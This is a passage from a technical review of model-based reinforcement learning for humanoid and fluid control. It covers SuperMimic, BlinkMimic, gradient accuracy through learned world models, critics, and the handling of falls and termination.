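All three angles are below 90 degrees, so a small enough step along any of the gradients would improve the predicted return. The last row shows why the local model has to keep training on the global model's rollouts as the controller changes. The reference has its own errors, though, and nobody can compute the true gradient for the physical robot.

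### Repairing a model that a controller has exploited

A simulator enforces at least approximate physics everywhere, but a model trained on video does not. The G1 controllers exploited this in two ways. In one, moving the hand into a lifting pose made the box jump into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed away from the box and pulled it closer with an invisible force.

Amigo and colleagues used these failures to decide which data to collect. They ran the exploiting controller on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the global model for 3,000 updates on the original data and all the new recordings, trained a new reward predictor, and trained the controller again. They did this seven times, adding 0.19 to 1 hour of data each time and 4.4 hours in total. The other 16.5 hours of data were "play", recordings of the robot moving about and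 handling objects without a fixed task.

This is the usual cycle of collecting data and refitting, but with far less data per round. A controller that exploits the model's errors is useful for choosing where to collect data, because it steers directly to the states where those errors raise the predicted reward. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to find badly modelled situations, then collected data there.

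The evidence for the repair is a set of rollouts in which the box jumps before the repair and not after. Amigo and colleagues did not compare the targeted recordings with another 4.4 hours of play, so the advantage of targeting is plausible but unmeasured. The method also suits only tasks in which a controller that exploits the model's errors can run on the real robot without damaging anything.

### Fresh trajectories for every update

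Like training on Jordan and Rumelhart's performance error, decoupling requires new trajectories from the source of the states for every update. Each update changes how the controller acts, so states recorded before the update no longer follow from its actions.

Inferred noise can make up for this over one step but not over many. Suppose the controller's average action at s = 1 was u = −0.4, it took exactly that action, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If an update changes the average action to −0.6, the recorded action is two standard deviations away, and its weight w is about 0.14. If all 16 steps of a rollout had this weight, the product would be about 10⁻¹⁴, and the trajectory would contribute almost nothing. SVG(1) can reuse old data because it needs only one step. DMO uses the old transitions in its buffer only to train the model.

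With 64 simulated robots and 16 steps, each DMO update uses 1,024 new transitions, so 4 million samples allow about 3,900 updates. Collecting this much data is practical in a fast simulator. In the 2026 extension, however, each new frame for the cube or the box takes four passes through a model with at least a billion parameters, and training one G1 controller used eight H100 GPUs. On a physical robot, each update would take robot time. This was practical for Westenbroek and colleagues because their controllers needed only seven or eight updates.

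SuperMimic and BlinkMimic instead roll out in the model from recorded states, so they can make many updates from the same data. Liao and colleagues use a single learned model for both the rollout and the gradient, so the accuracy of its predicted states matters again.

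## SuperMimic and BlinkMimic

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported that SuperMimic, trained for three hours on one graphics card, surpassed a controller trained for a week on 128 cards. In November, Chen introduced a successor, BlinkMimic, which cut training to 3.4 minutes on a smaller set of motions. Chen also measured how well the world model's gradients agree with the simulator's.

### Copying recorded motion

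The task is motion tracking, in which a controller has to make a robot follow a recording of human movement without falling. Actors walk, dance, fall and get up in a motion-capture studio, and software adapts the recordings to the robot's body, here the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the controller receives the last ten noisy sensor readings and the next ten frames of the recording, and outputs a target angle for each joint.

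Most of the reward consists of terms of the form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is an error in the position, orientation or velocity of the body parts and σ sets the tolerance. Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The usual score is the normalized return, the total reward over a clip divided by the largest possible total. A run ends early, with no reward for the rest of the clip, if the height of the robot's pelvis differs from the recording by more than 25 centimetres or its tilt differs by too much.

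Fussell, Bergamin and Holden (2021), in *SuperTrack*, explained that this task suits backpropagation through a learned model because the recording does not react to the character and the tracking error is a simple, differentiable function of the two poses. The model therefore only has to learn the physics of one body. Their system simulated 256 animated characters at a time. Its world model predicted the acceleration of every body part, and a fixed integration step turned them into the next pose. They fitted the model on stretches of 8 frames and trained the controller by backpropagating the tracking error through 32 imagined frames. The controller tracked motion better than one trained with PPO, in less time, and its quality depended less on how fast the simulator supplied data. SuperTrack had no critic, so the controller's training ignored everything after the 32nd frame.

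### The training loop

SuperMimic uses the same two window lengths but adds a critic and runs on a robot. As in the loop from the first section, it repeatedly collects data, refits the model and trains the controller in the frozen model. In each iteration, 4,096 simulated robots supply new data, and the buffer keeps the last 1,000 steps from each robot. The controller then trains on 4,096 imagined rollouts of 32 steps (0.64 seconds), and the critic learns from λ-returns on the same rollouts, as in Dreamer.

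The model is deterministic and has three layers of 2,048 units. The simulated robots differ in friction, joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, and the model receives these values from the simulator as inputs. The controller does not receive them, so it has to cope with any combination, which prepares it for a real robot whose friction is unknown. The program adds sensor noise to the observations after the model predicts them. Liao and colleagues left out the random pushes that an earlier training recipe used, because a deterministic model cannot predict them.

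The model is trained on 8-step sequences, but imagined rollouts are four times as long. Liao and colleagues report that the model stays stable over rollouts of any length, and attribute this to the 8-step training, in which the model has to recover from its own errors.

The simulated robots start half of their new episodes at random points in the motion library, and most of the others at points where the controller currently earns little reward. These choices affect the buffer, and therefore the starting states of the imagined rollouts, after a delay.

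### Three hours against a week

*SONIC* (2025) scaled up humanoid motion tracking with a larger network, more motion data and more computing power. Liao and colleagues compared SuperMimic with SONIC's released controller on 129,514 motions.

| | SONIC | SuperMimic | SuperMimic, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | 128 L40 GPUs, 7 days | 1 H100 GPU, 3 hours | 2 H100 GPUs, 9.8 hours |
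| GPU-hours | about 21,000 | 3 | about 20 |
| Training motion | 611 hours | 265 hours | 265 hours |
| Failed motions | 179 | 25 | 0 |

The GPU-hours of the first two runs differ by a factor of about 7,000. SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion, and an H100 has at most 5.5 times the peak speed of an L40. Dividing by both ratios still leaves a factor of more than 500.

The failure counts are less comparable than the costs. A motion counts as failed if it triggers SuperMimic's termination rule. SONIC's criterion also checks the height of the hands and feet, but it ignores orientation. SONIC's failures include all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls in the set. Both systems were also trained on these motions, so the counts do not measure how well either handles new ones.

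In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) tested that with their own implementation of SuperMimic. They trained it on 223 hours of motion and held out 353 motions that no actor performed in the training set. The final return was 0.949 on the unseen motions and 0.962 on the training motions, so the controller had learned much more than the individual clips. Some of the remaining failures come from the recordings. A handstand and its mirror image failed in every run, and following them would take up to 5.8 times the torque the robot's motors can supply.

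### What the gradient contributes

A comparison with PPO on LAFAN1, a set of 40 clips totaling about 2.5 hours, is better controlled because both methods used the same motions, reward, termination rule, observations and controller size. SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82 within 1.2 hours on one GPU. After 18 hours of training in the simulator, PPO reached 0.60 on one GPU, 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight.

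This advantage could come entirely from the speed of SuperMimic's world model, which runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator at the usual batch sizes. Liao and colleagues therefore also trained PPO on rollouts in the world model. On the walking and running clips, backpropagation reached PPO's best return with about 1/64 as many imagined steps. This is close to the comparison missing from the Dreamer papers, since both estimators learn from a world model of the same body, which has many action dimensions. The saving in computing time is smaller because the backward pass makes each imagined step take about four times as long, going by the speeds that *XMimic and XSoma* reports for a similar system.

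Lu and Chen take SuperMimic's success as evidence for using derivatives rather than for learned models. Their method ∇Mimic, which uses a simulator's exact derivatives, took 5.3 minutes to pass the score of 0.866 that SuperMimic reported on LAFAN1 after three hours, and it levelled off at 0.929. When they ran SuperMimic's official code in the same physics, it levelled off at 0.838. They attribute the learned model's earlier advantage to its speed. One SuperMimic iteration takes about 0.1 seconds by their estimate, whereas a similar update through the derivatives of the simulator MuJoCo Warp took 1.63 seconds. They had to write a faster simulator for this one robot to make exact gradients practical. For a body without such a simulator, a learned model is still the easier way to get derivatives quickly.

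### The horizon and the critic

Liao and colleagues trained with horizons from 8 to 128 steps, with and without the critic. Training without the critic failed at 16 steps or fewer. With the critic, a horizon of 16 steps gave the same result as 32 steps without it, and a horizon of 32 steps reached a return of 0.82 fastest. Lengthening the horizon from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled the time needed and lowered the final return.

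Controllers trained with and without the critic can have similar tracking scores but behave differently. Liao and colleagues pushed the simulated robot while it held a static pose. With the critic, it settled within 0.5 to 2.4 seconds after pushes of 0.5 to 4 metres per second. Without the critic, it kept stumbling even after the weakest push and fell after the strongest. Much of the benefit of a good recovery comes after the 0.64-second imagined rollout ends, so only the critic can reward the first steps towards recovery.

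One trained controller then ran on a real G1 without adjustment for individual motions. It performed a skipping jump, a side roll, a 90-degree flip and a 360-degree flip on the spot. Liao and colleagues do not report how often each motion succeeded.

A smaller study used the same world model to train the robot to follow velocity commands. One version learned from a reward for matching the commanded velocity, and the other learned to copy recorded motion given only the velocity. The reward-trained version was more accurate on 650 of 672 commands. The copying version fell on seven fast turns, which the motion library hardly covers. A task reward can therefore train behaviour that the recordings lack, provided the world model is accurate for that behaviour. This result comes from one run of each version.

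### Training in minutes

InstantTrack, an open-source implementation by Huy-Quang Dao, makes three changes to SuperMimic. It deploys a running average of the controller's weights, which is steadier than the latest weights. Its controller outputs a correction to the recorded joint angles instead of the angles themselves. It also trains with Muon, an optimiser that moves a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction, including those where the gradient is weak.

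BlinkMimic extends these changes. Its target is a return of at least 0.82 on the LAFAN1 clips, with no failed clips, at three checkpoints in a row. On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it reached this target in 3.4 minutes on average over three runs, compared with 7.4 minutes for InstantTrack. The Muon optimiser is the most important part of the method. When Chen replaced it with the common optimiser Adam and kept the other settings the same, the return stayed at about 0.81 even after 6,000 iterations, four times as many as the full method needed to reach 0.82.

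Most of the 3.4 minutes go into reaching a return of 0.82, and the last 26 seconds go into removing the remaining falls. In earlier versions, many of these falls came from one clip with a floor roll followed by a stand-up. The controller learned this clip easily when it trained on nothing else, but when it trained on the full library, only about 1% of practice started in the ten seconds before the difficult part. BlinkMimic therefore runs the averaged controller through the whole library every 125 iterations and starts 15% of new episodes shortly before the places where it falls. This reduced late failures from 18 to 9 over three runs, though such small counts could differ by chance.

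XMimic runs the same algorithm on four GPUs and reaches the target in 0.86 minutes. Data collection, model fitting and controller training run at the same time on separate GPUs, so the controller always trains in a model that is two iterations old. The delay increases the number of iterations by only about 10%.

### How far the gradients agree

Chen tested BlinkMimic's model by slightly shifting a sequence of actions and comparing the change in return that the model's derivatives predicted with the change in the simulator. The correlation between the two was 0.95 to 0.98 over one step, 0.80 to 0.89 over eight steps, and low over 32 steps, the length of the imagined rollouts.

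The 32-step test is probably harsher than training. The action sequence is fixed in advance, so the controller cannot correct a small deviation before it grows into a fall. In the earlier notation, the test multiplies the Jacobians A without the stabilising term BK. The sensitivity formula in the DDPPO section also predicts some decline, because every step adds Jacobian error.

Dang and Edelkamp tested the model's gradients while letting the controller react. They took 64-step gradients from the model, added a small shift along each gradient to the controller's actions, and measured what share of the predicted change in return appeared in the simulator. This share depended strongly on the size of the gradient. The table gives the shares for a controller trained with their variant of SuperMimic; those for SuperMimic's own controller differ by at most 0.05.

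| Size of the gradient, relative to the batch median | Share of the predicted change that the simulator confirms | Simulator's change has the predicted sign | Share that the model itself confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.89 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.45 | 88% | 0.87 |
| 10 to 30 | 0.07 | 72% | 0.22 |
| above 30 | 0.00 | 60% | 0.03 |

The last column shows the effect of the same shift inside the model, which helps distinguish two kinds of error. Between 3 and 10 times the median, the model's return mostly changes as its derivative predicts, but the simulator's does not, so the model is smooth but its slope is wrong. Above 10 times, the model's return no longer follows its derivative. These gradients hold over too short a distance to guide a step of that size, like the ripples that Parmas and colleagues found in PIPPS.

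As in ∇Mimic, a few large gradients strongly influence training. For SuperMimic's controller, the 0.5% of rollouts with gradients above 30 times the median contributed 22% of the total gradient size. Dang and Edelkamp therefore shorten any rollout's gradient that exceeds 10 times the median. This cap made a horizon of 64 steps usable. Without it, their 64-step version scored below the SuperMimic baseline, and adding the cap alone raised its return on unseen motions from 0.920 to 0.950. The full method, which also practises more on motions where the model and critic predict a low return, cut the number of unseen clips that kept failing from 14–19 to 3–7, out of 11,828.

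Lu and Chen compared the model's Jacobians with the exact ones along the same simulated trajectories, so differences in the states didn't affect the comparison. Half of the model's gradients were within about 25 degrees of the exact ones. Among the largest 0.1%, the model's gradient was typically less than half as long as the exact one, and sometimes pointed the opposite way.

### A frozen model and a perfect teacher

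The model's errors stay small where the controller acts because the program keeps refitting the model. Chen compared the predicted and simulated returns of successive controllers. After 1,000 iterations, the model overestimated the return by about 0.6%, and by no more for the next controllers than for the current one, so the optimiser was not moving towards the model's errors between refits. When Chen froze the model, the return stalled near 0.70 and 14 of the 40 clips failed. That test used only one run, but together with XMimic's result it suggests that a model a few iterations old does little harm, as long as it keeps up with the controller.

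The critic's role is harder to explain. The correlation between its slope and the true change in return was at most 0.11, yet training without it took 50% more iterations and never reached a return of 0.84. This may be because the objective multiplies the critic's value by the predicted probability that the robot is still upright at the end of the rollout. A critic with a poor slope can then still usefully estimate how much return the robot would lose by falling.

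To find out how much training could gain from better gradients, Chen trained the same network to copy the actions of an already trained controller. This "perfect teacher" supplies the right action, so no gradient has to pass through a model. Copying took 1,478 to 1,499 updates to reach a return of 0.82, while BlinkMimic took 1,306, one per iteration. Changing the optimiser from Adam to Muon sped up copying 2.3-fold. Chen concludes that the update rule limits training speed more than gradient accuracy does.

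The conclusion applies to reaching a score of 0.82, which is not demanding. Later in training, BlinkMimic's average return was about 0.86, well below ∇Mimic's 0.929. Dang and Edelkamp's cap also raised the final return by changing only which gradients the controller follows. A better gradient may therefore matter little in the first minutes and more for the last improvements in precision. The teacher's number of updates is not a lower limit either, because the teacher trained without BlinkMimic's step-size schedule, and BlinkMimic used slightly fewer updates.

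### Rewards without a slope

Even with a perfect model, the controller gets no gradient where the reward is flat. The tracking reward exp(−e²/σ²) is nearly flat far from the target, so the largest errors give the controller almost no gradient. For body-part positions, σ is 0.3 metres. The slope is steepest at an error of 21 centimetres and falls to 30% of its maximum at 47 centimetres and 3.5% at 67 centimetres.

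InstantTrack's correction to the recorded joint angles avoids much of this, because even an untrained controller starts near the recorded pose. Without the correction, BlinkMimic needed 23% more iterations to reach 0.82. SuperTrack had also used such corrections, and its loss summed absolute errors, whose slope does not shrink as the error grows.

A reward for success or failure is flat almost everywhere. *ABPT* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a racing drone that earns one reward for approaching a gate and a fixed bonus for flying through it. The bonus has a derivative of zero, so backpropagation trains the drone only to approach. In the paper's tests in a differentiable simulator, plain backpropagation did worst on this task, and SHAC did much worse than PPO, which does not differentiate the reward.

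SHAC's critic covers only rewards after the rollout ends, so it misses a gate that the drone passes during the rollout. ABPT averages the usual gradient with the gradient of a critic applied at the start of the rollout. This critic learns the value of passing the gate from experience, and its estimate can rise smoothly as the drone gets closer. The drone trained with ABPT ended with a higher reward than the one trained with PPO. ABPT needs a critic with an accurate slope, which BlinkMimic did not have.

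### Falls and other cut-offs

Ending a run when the robot falls creates the same difficulty, because a slight change in the actions usually does not affect whether the run ends. SuperMimic's model therefore predicts a probability of termination, d, at each step. The weight on later rewards starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − d at every step. Suppose 30 more steps would each earn a reward of 1. If a change in the action raises the probability of falling at the next step by 0.01, the predicted return drops by 0.3, and the gradient pushes the controller away from that change.

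BlinkMimic computes the probability from the distance to the cut-off with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped step. As a side effect, a robot close to the cut-off loses part of its reward even if it never crosses it. XSoma avoids this by using the exact cut-off to calculate the return and the sigmoid only in the backward pass, like the straight-through estimator in DreamerV2. ∇Mimic never differentiates the cut-off but adds a penalty that begins at a height error of 8 centimetres, before the run ends at 25.

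How much special treatment of falls matters depends on the rest of the reward. When Lu and Chen removed all of it from an earlier version of ∇Mimic, the return changed by at most 0.01, since the tracking reward already penalises a robot that starts to topple. XSoma trains the G1 to walk at a commanded speed, with no recording to follow. The robot did not learn to avoid falls with a horizon of 32 steps, but it did with 48, even without a critic.

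### Limits of the humanoid results

Most of this evidence comes from the Unitree G1. Liao and colleagues trained only on flat ground without objects, but *XMimic and XSoma* reports training on rough terrain with height differences of a few centimetres. Its world model learns only the robot's dynamics, and the program reads the ground height from the simulator's map. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) and *Myodyssey* (2026) apply SuperMimic's loop to simulated muscle-driven human bodies, and *Myodyssey* uses 182.4 hours of recorded motion.

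SuperMimic's model learns only from simulated transitions, so it reproduces the simulator's mistakes about friction, motors and contact. In the robot tests, these mistakes were tolerable for four motions. BlinkMimic, XMimic and XSoma have not yet run on a robot. Liao and colleagues say that training was very stable across several random seeds but do not show the variation. Several of Chen's gradient tests used a single run.

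### Water jets and a swimming eel

A humanoid's physical state is small enough for the model to predict all of it. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid–Solid Interaction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to systems in which most of the state is moving water. In three tasks, a nozzle holds balls in the air or moves them around with a jet of water. In the fourth, a 12-segment eel follows a path by pushing against the water.

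The simulators track tens of thousands of particles or grid cells, but the world model predicts only the bodies, the nozzle and a short description of the flow. That description is 64 numbers for the jets and the water's velocity at 24 points beside the eel. Without it, the controller did not learn to balance two balls. On three of the four tasks, the world model also receives the last few states and actions, which helps because the water about to hit a ball has already left the nozzle.

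The simulated nozzle emits a whole number of particles, so differentiating the simulator would give no slope with respect to the flow rate. The learned model does give one, because it varies smoothly with the flow rate. Zhang and colleagues also smooth the cut-offs in the jet tasks, replacing the line below which a ball counts as fallen with a sigmoid 2 millimetres wide. At 1 centimetre from the line, the sigmoid's slope is less than 3% of its maximum, so the controller gets little gradient from it until shortly before a fall.

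The earlier warning has to come from the critic, because the balancing task lasts up to 8,000 steps and the imagined rollouts only 16. In another task, the nozzle carries a ball to a series of goals, with 250 steps for each. Without the critic, training on this task failed at every horizon tested.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the leading earlier controller for such systems, which does not learn a world model. After 300,000 simulated steps, their method kept both balls in the air for all 8,000 steps in each of ten tests, and its final return was about four times the earlier controller's. In the ball-carrying task, it matched the earlier controller's final return with a seventh of the data. It also guided the eel through all 25 test paths, while the earlier controller never completed more than 52%.

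They also tested whether the model could rank actions correctly. From each of 32 states, they ran 16 slightly different action sequences in both the simulator and the model, and ranked them by return. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for balancing, 0.80 for carrying, 0.79 for moving two balls in a circle and 0.69 for the eel. In the jet tasks, the predicted ball positions were off by 2 to 6 millimetres over the 16 imagined steps, for balls with a radius of 50 millimetres. The results come from one training run per task, and no one has yet tried the method with real water.
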